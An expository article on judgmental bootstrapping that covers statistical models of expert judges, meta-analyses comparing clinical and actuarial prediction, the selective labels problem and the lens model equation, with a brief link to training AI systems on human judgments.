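# Judgmental bootstrapping: statistical models of expert judges and what they imply for training AI on human judgment

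## Experts, formulas and models of experts

Judgmental bootstrapping means fitting a statistical formula to an expert's past judgments and then using the formula in the expert's place. The analyst needs a record of what the expert decided in a set of cases and what information the expert had about each one. The formula is fitted without data on actual outcomes, yet in many published comparisons it predicts outcomes better than the expert does. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, described the effect as pervasive. Psychologists did most of the early work in the 1960s and 1970s, much of it on clinical diagnosis and university admissions.

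An admissions officer at a graduate school might rate each applicant from 0 to 100 on how well they are likely to do, based on their undergraduate grade average, a test score and letters of recommendation. Researchers call the officer, whose judgments they are studying, the judge. They call the grades, score and letters cues. The criterion is the outcome or standard that determines whether a rating is right or wrong.

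In a real study of this kind at the University of Oregon, Dawes used as his criterion the ratings that the psychology faculty gave in 1969 to students admitted between 1964 and 1967. The ratings ran from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). These ratings are themselves opinions, but Dawes defended using them, arguing that faculty impressions largely determine what job, if any, a student gets afterwards.

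### Three ways to predict the same thing

One way to predict how an applicant will do is to ask the officer. Psychologists call it clinical judgment when someone in any profession combines the information about a case in their head. Rorer preferred the word "subjective" to "clinical", because clinicians are not the only people who do this, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, a paper first given at a conference on medical education in 1971.

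Another way is to fit a formula to records of how earlier students turned out. This is called an actuarial model. Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction set off much of the research comparing such models with experts. Rorer describes how a medical school would build one. The school picks a criterion of success, lists the variables that seem likely to predict it, and finds past students for whom it has data on both. A statistical procedure then assigns a weight to each variable. The school uses the weights to rank new applicants and admits from the top until the class is full.

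A model of the judge follows the same recipe with one substitution: the officer's ratings take the place of the students' results. Side by side, the two formulas look like this:

Actuarial model: student's later result ≈ a + b₁ × grades + b₂ × test score + b₃ × letters

Model of the judge: officer's rating ≈ c + d₁ × grades + d₂ × test score + d₃ × letters

The cues are the same, but the weights usually differ because the b's reflect what mattered for the students and the d's reflect what mattered to the officer. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, distinguished actuarial models from bootstrapping models in the same terms. He held that both kinds predict better than human judges when the cues and the criterion can be quantified.

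The formulas also require different data. The school can build a model of the officer as soon as the officer has rated enough files. For an actuarial model, it has to wait for the students to finish, and it has no results for the applicants it turned away. The wait can be too long to be practical. A department may really want to predict the shape of a career, which nobody could assess until some 20 years after the doctorate. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, therefore recommends bootstrapping where outcome data are missing or poor, and a model fitted to outcomes everywhere else.

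### Weights, least squares and correlation

Dawes illustrates the role of the weights with two applicants. One has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3; the other has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that the second applicant's better grades make up for some of the lower score, and the weights in a linear formula set exactly how much. The second applicant is 70 test points lower and 0.4 of a grade point higher, so she comes out ahead if a full grade point is worth more than 175 test points, and behind if it is worth less.

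Least-squares regression is the usual way of finding the weights. It chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the formula's answers and the recorded ones. Squaring keeps overestimates from cancelling underestimates, and it counts one large miss more heavily than several small ones. *Guessing means*, a teaching page from the University of Pennsylvania, has an example with six students, in which two marks, P and M, predict a third, F. The fitted formula is F = 0.71 × M + 0.33 × P − 2.3. For a student with 80 on P and 90 on M, it predicts 88.3; the actual mark was 91.

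Correlation measures how closely two columns of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (perfect agreement up to a change of scale). It is computed by expressing each number as its distance from its column's mean in standard deviations (a measure of the column's typical spread), then multiplying the paired distances and averaging the products. The same teaching page compares correct answers of 71, 77, 79, 83 and 89 with a judge's answers of 69, 79, 80, 85 and 87, which gives a correlation of 0.956. The answers from the model of that judge match the correct ones when the decimals are dropped, and their correlation with the correct answers is almost 1. These five classroom cases show how a formula fitted only to a judge's answers can be closer to the truth than the answers themselves, but they aren't evidence that this happens in practice.

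Correlation doesn't measure whether a judge's scores are too high or too low overall. If the judge had given each of those five cases ten more points, the correlation would still be 0.956. Much of the research on judges and formulas evaluates them by correlation, so an officer who is uniformly too generous does no worse for it.

### Bias and noise

Suppose the officer rates one application on five separate days, forgetting it in between, and gives 72, 78, 75, 71 and 79. Suppose the right answer, by the school's criterion, is 70. The errors are 2, 8, 5, 1 and 9, and the average of their squares is 35.

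That figure splits exactly into two parts. The officer's average rating is 75, which is 5 points too high, and this systematic error is the bias. Around the average, the ratings scatter by −3, 3, 0, −4 and 4. The scatter is noise, variation in judgments of the same case that follows no stable policy, where a policy is the stable part of how a judge turns cues into judgments. The average of the squared scatter, its variance, is 10. So:

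mean squared error = squared bias + noise variance

35 = 5² + 10

The identity holds for any set of repeated judgments with a fixed right answer. For a pool of applicants, each term is averaged across the applicants. Biases are squared before they are averaged, so a bias of +5 on one applicant does not cancel a bias of −5 on another.

A formula gives the same answer whenever the cues are the same, so a perfect model of the officer's policy would rate this application 75 every time, with a squared error of 25. The improvement comes entirely from removing noise, so its size depends on how much of the judge's error is noise. Suppose two officers both have a mean squared error of 37, but one has a bias of 1 and a noise variance of 36, while the other has a bias of 6 and a noise variance of 1. A good model could remove nearly all of the first officer's error but almost none of the second's.

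An officer's judgment can also depend on the time and information available. A fast judgment is one made quickly, with little information or thought, such as after two minutes on the grades and test score with the letters unopened. A considered judgment is the one the same officer would reach after adequate time, information and reflection. The two may differ by more than noise. A hurried officer might lean on the test score in every file because a single number is quick to take in, and averaging many hurried ratings would not remove that tendency. If the school wants the officer's considered opinion, the considered judgment is the criterion, and the hurried ratings have a bias and a noise variance relative to it.

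### Collecting information and combining it

Rorer points out that we can predict better either by improving our measures or by making better use of the ones we have. Research on judges and formulas is mostly about the second. A typical study gives the judge and the formula the same coded cues and compares how well each combines them.

Dawes thought that experts know what to look for and whether each sign counts for or against an outcome, but are poor at combining the signs into an overall judgment. His best illustration is a study by Einhorn (1972), in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity. All the patients later died. The overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients survived, but the features the doctors had coded did predict survival when they were combined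 in a regression formula.

The formula in Einhorn's study was useless without the doctors, and an admissions formula also depends on people. Someone has to decide that letters of recommendation belong among the cues, and someone has to read each letter and give it a number. Choosing the cues for a model of a judge is harder than it looks, because judges do not always know what influences them. Armstrong gives the example of an interviewer who believes that she is attending to job skills but may be partly influenced by the candidate's height, looks or accent.

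The restriction to coded cues was deliberate. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) argued that one cannot study how a clinician weighs information without knowing exactly what information the clinician had. He therefore required a fixed set of variables, the same for every patient, each expressed in numbers or ordered categories. He granted that real clinicians also draw on interviews and impressions that vary from patient to patient. A result obtained under his conditions is good evidence about how judges combine information, but weak evidence about an officer who phones a referee and learns something that was not in any file.

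### From corn judges to "bootstrapping"

The earliest known model of a judge predicted how experts would rate corn. Armstrong reports that experts in the 1910s rated ears of corn in the spring to predict the size of the crop, and that Hughes, in a study published in 1917, had experts rate 500 ears. The experts largely agreed with one another. Hughes built a model of a typical expert, which followed the experts' ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The model's weights showed that the experts put too much emphasis on the length of the ear. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts themselves were, so we can't tell from his study whether the model beat them.

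Other evidence from the same year supports this. In *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, Love and Wentz found that length, weight, number of kernel rows and most other visible traits of a seed ear were too weakly related to yield to help judge it. They concluded that the points on the show judges' score card were purely for show. Agreement among the experts did not guarantee that they were right.

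Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, took up Hughes's data in a 1923 article. He had doubted the corn experts for years. According to *Henry Wallace and statistics*, he began trials on the family farm while still a student, to find out whether the recommended ways of selecting seed corn had any value. Armstrong credits Hughes with the model and Wallace with the general lesson that thinking jobs could be studied as systematically as manual ones, while Dawes names only Wallace, for proposing linear models as a way to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind".

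Psychologists arrived at the idea separately. In the 1950s, Kenneth Hammond applied the lens model, a framework for studying how people use information from their surroundings, to clinical judgment. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes this as the precursor of much of the later research on "policy capturing", which Armstrong treats as another name for judgmental bootstrapping.

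In 1960, Hoffman described a judgment mathematically as a weighted sum of the cues. He tried this on judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rated the same profiles again several days later. For one judge, the weighted sum correlated 0.948 with the ratings, while the reliability of those ratings, a measure of how well they repeat, was only 0.876.

Hoffman called his formulas for judges "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share a chemical formula but differ in crystal structure. A formula can likewise describe a judge's ratings correctly without showing how the judge thinks, and Hoffman did not claim that judges calculated their ratings with such a formula. One psychologist explained at length that he read personality scores in patterns, with some scales counting only in pairs. Hoffman built a formula that included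 those pairings, and it correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings. A plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman acknowledged that one judge proves little, but the result helps explain why later researchers were content with simple formulas.

These were still ways of describing judges. Researchers moved toward replacing judges when several of them noticed that a model could be more accurate than the person it described. Robyn Dawes named this effect "bootstrapping" in a 1971 paper on the decisions of a graduate admissions committee he served on. The name refers to forecasters pulling themselves up by their own bootstraps. Armstrong calls it unfortunate because statisticians use the same word for an unrelated method, drawing repeated samples from a single data set to estimate how uncertain a result is. The longer name "judgmental bootstrapping" has stuck because it distinguishes the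 two.

AI developers now face a problem like the admissions officer's. They train systems on many human judgments, most of them fast and inconsistent, but want the systems to reproduce the judgments the same people would reach on reflection. Is a model fitted to the fast judgments any closer to the considered ones, or is it only more consistent?

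## Expert judgment against formulas fitted to outcomes

Formulas fitted to outcomes usually predict at least as well as experts do. That finding led to the later idea that a model of a judge might predict better than the judge. Paul Meehl's 1954 book posed the underlying question in a form that later researchers kept. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) restates it as whether actuarial rules or clinical judgments predict more accurately, given a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data.

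The comparison covers only questions with a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will violate parole. Meehl thought open-ended questions required clinical expertise. The expert and the formula must receive the same information, which can be of any kind, including interview notes, as long as someone has put it into a form the formula can use. The score is average accuracy over many cases, so a brilliant insight about one patient counts no more than a routine success with another.

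Many of the studies compare experts with "mechanical" methods, meaning any step-by-step procedure that a computer could carry out, such as an income threshold for a tax credit. These include actuarial models, but also scores that simply add up the cues. A mechanical method that outperforms experts therefore does not always use weights fitted to outcomes.

### Parole in Illinois

The earliest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to identify facts about prisoners that were associated with success after release. He chose 21 factors, including age, type of offence, previous offences and whether the man had ever held a job. Each man scored 1 or 0 on each factor, and Burgess added up the points. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one violated parole, a rate of 1.5% in the copy of Burgess's table that Schuessler reprints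 in an article on parole prediction. Of the 25 men with fewer than five points, 19 reoffended.

Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and doubtful cases. Accounts of the study agree on how well two psychiatrists did but disagree about the formula. Recht's figures differ from those Meehl gave in his book, in a passage that *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces.

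| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Another psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, according to Recht | 86% | 51% |
| Burgess's score, according to Meehl | 76% | 69% |

In Recht's figures, the score does at least as well as both psychiatrists in every column. In Meehl's, the psychiatrists do better than the score at predicting success and worse at predicting violation. The most likely explanation is that the two accounts apply different cutoffs to the same table. Recht predicts success for anyone with at least ten favourable factors. A lower cutoff would shift the results in the direction of Meehl's figures. Only the men with the worst scores would be predicted to violate, so a larger share of those predictions would be correct. Some risky men would also move into the group predicted to succeed,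 lowering the hit rate there.

Moving the cutoff alone can make a formula look better or worse than an expert on one kind of error. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that the differences between diagnostic rules and doctors probably come from different thresholds for declaring a disease present. Which method is preferable then depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

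Accounts also differ on the size of the study. Meehl and Recht both describe 1,000 men and two psychiatrists. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) give 3,000 men and three psychiatrists, and say the earlier number was a mistake, probably made because each of three prisons supplied 1,000 cases. In every account, the formula made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists left an unknown share undecided. If those were the hard cases, the psychiatrists' hit rates overstate how accurate they would have been across all the men.

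### Other early comparisons

Much of the other early evidence came from universities. In a study Sarbin published in 1943, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota by putting two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation fitted to earlier students. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, also predicted the grades. They had the same two numbers, several more test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview.

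The equation's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors' predictions. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly, but in 1996 he and Grove called the gap for men significant. With only 73 men, the 1954 conclusion looks safer. On either reading, the counsellors' extra information gave them no measurable advantage over the equation.

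A larger study by Melton had 14 counsellors predict the grades of 543 freshmen, each after an interview of about an hour. Eleven of them were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were not significantly more accurate. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the equation alone, though this result was of borderline significance. Experts did better at Harvard in 1936, where three members of the freshman dean's office and a formula were compared on 100 students. All four sets of predictions correlated with grades in the 0.60s, and the formula had the second-highest correlation.

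Some formulas relied on the experts' own impressions. Wittman (1941) built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its 30 items came from psychiatric examinations and social histories, and some were highly interpretive, such as a Freudian judgment of the patient's character. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, guided by earlier studies. According to Grove and Meehl, the scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatric staff. Grove and Meehl suspect that knowing their own forecasts influenced how the staff later rated the outcomes, which would have raised the staff's measured accuracy.

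By 1954 Meehl had counted 16 to 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with actuarial ones, depending on how strictly he defined relevance. In all but one, the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. He was cautious about the result. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and the reports gave little information about the clinicians' skill. Some studies had also tested equations on the same people used to fit them, which makes an equation look more accurate than it would be for new people.

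### What the meta-analyses count

Later meta-analyses pooled these comparisons across many studies. The largest covers 136 studies of health or human behaviour published in English since the 1920s. Grove and Meehl summarized it in 1996, and Grove, Zald and colleagues published it in full in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. The studies contained 617 comparisons, because many tested several experts or several formulas.

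Grove's team included a study only if both methods predicted the same cases and the formula had no information that the expert lacked. In most of the studies, the expert had more information than the formula. The team took the median difference within each study so that each study counted once, however many comparisons it contained. They called the result a tie unless the difference was large enough to matter in practice. The threshold was the difference between hit rates of 50% and 60%, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. Because they transformed the hit rates before comparing them, a smaller difference was enough near the top of the scale, roughly 90% against 95%.

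By this measure, the formula won in 64 studies, the methods tied in 64 and the expert won in eight. Those eight studies had no obvious subject matter or type of expert in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the experts having more information than the formula. They also found that experts' experience and years of training made little or no difference to how they compared with the formula.

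Recht's summary of this work calls the 136 studies "predictions" and gives the threshold as about five percentage points. The abstract of the 2000 paper reports that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Many of the remaining studies were ties. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because formulas usually cost less. Lower cost is a good reason to use a formula, but it isn't evidence that the formula is more accurate.

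Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) concentrated on statistical methods. Recht reports that 52% of their 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% showed similar performance and 10% favoured clinical judgment. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* describes the same work as a meta-analysis of 67 studies in which statistical methods had a 13% advantage in accuracy overall and 17% for violent or criminal behaviour. But the 13% figure comes from the 48 comparisons, which were the most stringent subset.

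The evidence closest to the admissions officer is about hiring and university admissions. In 2013 Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. In every study the expert had access to whatever the formula used, and often to more. The average correlations with later results were:

| Criterion | Formula | Expert |
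|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Job advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as completing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap between formulas and experts is largest for job performance. The formulas' correlation of 0.44 accounts for about 19% of the variance in performance, while the experts' correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8%. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a moderately selective employer could make a quarter fewer correct hiring decisions by relying on expert judgment instead of a formula to combine the data.

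Overfitting could explain some of the formula's advantage. Least-squares weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample used to fit them, so the formula's correlation shrinks for new people. Under the strictest correction for this, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five criteria, although experts did not do better than the formula on either. Eight of the 25 samples avoided the problem because they used equal weights, which are not fitted to data.

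In Kuncel and colleagues' table of 25 samples, the formula has the higher uncorrected correlation in 24. The exception is a 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with later achievement and the formula 0.54. If we apply the threshold that Grove's team used, the formula wins in 18 samples, the experts win in one, and six are ties, although several of these results are very close to the threshold.

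| Meta-analysis | Unit | Formula ahead | About equal | Expert ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 studies | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Kuncel and colleagues, using Grove's threshold | 25 samples | 72% | 24% | 4% |

The rows are not independent. For example, Sarbin's counsellors appear in the literature behind both Meehl's book and Kuncel's table. Even so, it is hard to find a large set of comparisons in which experts beat the formula more than about a tenth of the time.

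In most of these studies, the experts combined the information however they liked. Forensic psychologists have since developed structured professional judgment, in which assessors rate a fixed list of research-supported risk factors and then make an overall judgment without a formula. Palo Alto University reports that this predicts violence about as well as actuarial scoring does, citing among others a 2011 review by Singh, Grann and Fazel of 68 studies with 25,980 participants. Viljoen and colleagues found in 2025 that structured tools of both types beat unstructured judgment. Having experts consider the same relevant facts every time may therefore close much of the gap between experts and formulas. However, another review by Singh, Grann and Fazel found a serious weakness in this literature, which is that studies by a tool's own designers reported about twice the predictive validity that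 independent studies did.

### Why averaging favours the formula

Recht thinks the result is unsurprising because the rules of Meehl's comparison almost guarantee it. His argument starts with N cases. Each case i has recorded data xᵢ and an outcome yᵢ, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster makes a prediction pᵢ for each case, and a scoring rule S(p, y) scores each prediction against its outcome. The forecaster's overall score is the average across all N cases.

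Next, Recht requires that cases with the same recorded data get the same prediction. We can then sort the cases into groups with identical records. If nₓ cases have record x, and the event happens in a fraction qₓ of them, the average score is:

average score = sum over all records x of (nₓ/N) × [qₓ × S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) × S(pₓ, 0)]

Within each group, the best prediction depends only on the scoring rule and on qₓ, the group's rate, not on individual cases. Anyone who wants the best average has to work out that rate, and working out rates from records is what actuaries do. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best way to act.

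The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them will violate parole. Predicting 30% for each man gives an average score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Predicting any other single probability p for all of them gives a worse average, 0.21 + (p − 0.3)².

The argument depends heavily on the requirement that identical records get identical predictions. A psychiatrist who has met the 100 men will want to tell them apart. Suppose she gives half of them a 10% risk and half a 50% risk. If her groups are arbitrary, with 15 violators in each, her average score is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 the table gets by giving everyone 30%. If she is exactly right, with five violators in the low group and 25 in the high group, her score is 0.17, which is better than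 the table's. If the low group has ten violators and the high group 20, she has picked out men who are twice as risky as the others, but exaggerating the difference cancels the whole benefit and leaves her score at 0.21, the same as the table's.

An expert can therefore beat the group rate, but only by knowing something relevant that the record omits and by not overstating it. Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice a decisive fact that no table contains, such as a broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at home. He thought we should decide whether to trust such claims by counting how often the clinician has been right when calling a case different.

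Recht's argument is weaker as an explanation of why actual formulas win. Its best rule is calculated from outcomes that are already known, whereas a real actuary has to estimate the rates from past cases. With 21 yes-or-no factors there are 2,097,152 possible records, so most would never occur in a sample of even 3,000 prisoners. Burgess avoided this problem by assuming that only the total mattered, which left 22 possible scores. A formula based on a bad simplification could easily lose to a good psychiatrist. The argument also assumes that the expert and the formula have the same information, but in most of the studies Grove's team collected, the expert had more. Experts still rarely won, which shows how little they gained from the extra information. That is an empirical finding and doesn't follow from any theorem about averages.

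*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, a set of notes on the literature begun in 2004, also cautions that the experiments may not reflect the conditions in which clinicians normally work, since people often judge well when problems reach them in a familiar form. This objection applies less to the studies of counsellors who interviewed their own students than to those in which experts only read coded profiles.

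### What a good average leaves open

Past rates are useful only if future cases resemble past ones. Recht points out that populations change and statistical rules become outdated. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, but medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. Someone has to notice when the patients or treatments have changed, and experience could help with that.

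Kuncel and colleagues are less convinced by this argument, at least in hiring. They know of no evidence that experts adapt to changing jobs better than formulas do, and they note that the main dimensions of managerial performance have stayed much the same for decades. If a job did change abruptly, they would ask the expert for new weights and use those in the formula. Recht concedes that if new cases have nothing in common with old ones, the clinician can't predict them any better than the actuary can.

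A formula can also beat experts and still be too inaccurate to use. Palo Alto University cites a 2012 review of violence risk tools covering 24,827 people, in which only 41% of those classed as high risk later committed a violent offence. Low-risk classifications were much more accurate, with 91% proving correct.

Suicide is even harder to predict because it is so rare. Researchers pooled 53 studies, found in a search that ran to April 2025, of machine-learning algorithms for predicting suicide and hospital-treated self-harm. The algorithms flagged between 45% and 82% of the people who would come to harm and correctly ruled out 91% to 95% of those who would not. Suppose a positive result is ten times as likely for someone who will attempt suicide as for someone who won't, which is slightly better than the algorithms managed. If one person in 10,000 will attempt suicide, only about one in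 1,000 people flagged would be a true case. The researchers concluded that the algorithms are not accurate enough for screening or deciding who gets treatment, and that would be true even if clinicians did worse.

Large language models are hard to classify as either clinical or actuarial methods. They can use free text, which older formulas could not, and they make predictions without anyone fitting weights to outcomes for the task. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to assess the risk of rearrest. They compared the answers with those of a conventional machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables. One of the language models, GPT-5, predicted better than the conventional model, but its written justifications did not reliably explain its predictions.

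The language models had transcripts while the trained model had administrative records, so this comparison differs somewhat from Meehl's. GPT-5's advantage may come from the richer information, a better way of combining it, or both. A sample of 113 is also small for picking the best of seven models. Still, the result weakens the old assumption that only a human can use what a prisoner says at a hearing.

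### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these comparisons need outcomes, and institutions often learn the outcome only for people an expert has approved. Like the medical school with its rejected applicants, a parole board can't observe whether the prisoners it kept in prison would have been arrested if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, using "label" to mean the recorded outcome for a case.

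Suppose 200 prisoners have identical records. The board interviews them all, releases the 100 who seem steadiest, and sees ten of those rearrested. A formula fitted to the released men estimates a 10% risk for this record. If 40 of the other 100 would have been rearrested, the true rate is 25%, and releasing all 200 would lead to 50 rearrests instead of the predicted 20. The formula would underestimate the risk because the board had already held back the men who interviewed badly. But if the interviews had no predictive value, the men the board refused would be no riskier than the men it released, and the 10% would hold for everyone. We can't determine which of these is true from data on the released men alone.

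The problem matters most when a study claims that a formula should replace the people who made the original decisions. In earlier work, Laqueur and Copus estimated that a parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the overall or violent-felony arrest rate, and could have eliminated racial disparities in release. They describe the estimate as conservative, but it still depends on how many of the people who stayed in prison would have been arrested if released.

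Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly solved the problem in a study of bail decisions in New York City. Court judges there receive broadly similar cases, but some release more defendants than others. The researchers took the defendants released by lenient court judges, whose outcomes were known, and had an algorithm choose which of them to detain until the release rate matched that of the stricter court judges. They could then compare the crime that followed under the algorithm's choices with the crime that followed under the stricter court judges' choices. The method can test an algorithm's choice of additional people to detain, but it can't test the release of people the lenient court judges would have detained.

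Selection also affects the figures on hiring. Employers have performance records only for the people they hired, who differ from one another less than the applicants did, and that narrower range lowers correlations. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for this and expect that a correction would widen the formula's lead. But a correction could also narrow the lead if employers hired people because an expert rated them highly. Those hired would have similar expert ratings but may have quite different formula scores, so selection would lower the expert's correlation more than the formula's.

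A model of the judge doesn't have this gap in its data, because the admissions officer rated the rejected applicants too.

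## Why a model of a judge can be more accurate than the judge

To build a model of the admissions officer, an analyst starts by finding out which cues she uses. Armstrong suggests asking her open questions and then asking several other officers, in case she leaves something out. The list has to be short because, in his view, regression can seldom handle more than five cues. The analyst then has the officer rate a large number of files, records the cues in each one, and regresses her ratings on the cues.

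The regression splits each rating into a fitted part, the formula's value for that file, and a residual, the remainder. If the officer gave an applicant 78 and the formula gives 74, the residual is 4. The analyst keeps the weights, discards the residuals and applies the formula to new applicants. For applicants from a different population, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a variant that combines expert judgment with a predictive model from another domain to generate the training data.

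Whether the formula predicts better than the officer depends on what was in the residuals. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, pointed out that boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction add noise to judgments, which can only lower their accuracy. But residuals may also contain knowledge that a weighted sum can't express. The officer may know, for instance, that poor grades matter less when a letter explains them. The formula discards both the noise and the knowledge, so it is more accurate than the officer only if removing the noise helps more than losing the knowledge hurts.

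### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model in his work on perception. In a diagram of the model, lines spread out from the criterion on one side to the cues in the middle, then converge on the judgment on the other side, like light passing through a lens. Brunswik wanted to describe people and their surroundings in the same terms. The cues are imperfect signs of the criterion, and the judge uses them imperfectly. Her accuracy depends on how well her use of the cues matches their relationship to the criterion.

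Measuring that match takes a set of cases with both judgments and outcomes, so that the analyst can fit an actuarial model and a model of the judge to the same cues. Hammond and two colleagues worked out how the officer's accuracy depends on these two regressions, and Tucker rewrote their equation in 1964 in the form that researchers still use:

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Every symbol in it is a correlation.

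rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the officer's ratings and the students' results.

Rₑ is the correlation between the students' results and the best weighted sum of the cues for predicting them. It is a property of the task, so if grades, scores and letters predict those results poorly, Rₑ is low for every officer.

Rₛ is linear consistency, the correlation between the officer's ratings and the output of her own model. It equals 1 if a weighted sum reproduces her ratings exactly.

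G is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas. It measures how closely the linear part of the officer's policy agrees with the best linear formula for the task. If the cues tend to rise and fall together, her weights can differ a good deal from the best ones without lowering G much.

C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is positive if applicants whom the officer rates higher than the formula for her ratings predicts also tend to do better than the formula for outcomes predicts. According to *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), C can differ from zero when the analyst has left out a cue or the judge uses cues nonlinearly.

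The equation follows from the properties of least squares. On a standardized scale, each rating is Rₛ times its fitted part plus √(1 − Rₛ²) times its residual, and each student's result splits the same way, with Rₑ in place of Rₛ. The average product of rating and result is their correlation. The two fitted parts contribute G·Rₑ·Rₛ, and the two residuals contribute the term with C. The mixed products average to zero because least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every cue.

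Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, call the equation a mathematical identity. It holds for any judge, however she thinks, on the cases used to fit both regressions. It is only approximate on new cases, which is why Karelaia and Hogarth say that a proper test of a model needs cases that were not used to fit it.

### How much the model gains

The model of the judge consists only of the fitted part of her ratings, so its correlation with the criterion is G·Rₑ. Subtracting the judge's own achievement gives the gain:

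gain = G·Rₑ − rₐ = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The term with (1 − Rₛ) is the accuracy the officer loses by departing from her own formula, and the term with C is the accuracy she gains back from those departures.

Suppose that G, Rₑ and Rₛ are all 0.8 and C is 0.05. Both square roots are then 0.6.

Model: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

Judge: 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.512 + 0.018 = 0.53

The model gains 0.11, although it contains nothing that the analyst didn't get from the officer. For her to do better than her model, her departures from it would have to be worth more than they cost:

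C > G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) / [√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)] = 0.128 / 0.36 ≈ 0.36

That condition is hard to meet, especially if part of her residuals is noise. Noise is unrelated to the students' results, so it lowers C. If noise made up half the variance of her residuals, the other half would have to correlate about 0.50 with the part of the students' results that the cues don't predict.

The example is realistic in one sense. Across 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth found averages of 0.81 for G, 0.79 for Rₑ, 0.80 for Rₛ and 0.05 for C. However, they entered zero for C in the many experimental papers that didn't report it. They considered this reasonable because of how the experimenters had generated the data, but the average of 0.05 is therefore partly an assumption.

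The break-even value of C can also be much lower than 0.36. Goldberg calculated the terms for 29 clinical psychologists who had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The criterion was whether the patient had been diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. Psychologists at the time believed that the two groups differed in the pattern of their scores. If they were right, a weighted sum should have been a poor substitute for a clinician. The table gives Goldberg's values and the break-even C they imply.

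| Ratings | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | Actual C | Break-even C | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clinician, all 861 patients | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | Model |
| Typical clinician, one group of 181 patients | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.06 | Clinician |
| Average of all 29 clinicians, all 861 patients | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.09 | Clinicians' average |

In the group of 181 patients, the clinicians' policies agreed poorly with the best formula (G was only 0.24). Even a model that follows such a policy perfectly predicts poorly, so a modest amount of valid information in the residuals was enough to make the clinicians more accurate than their models.

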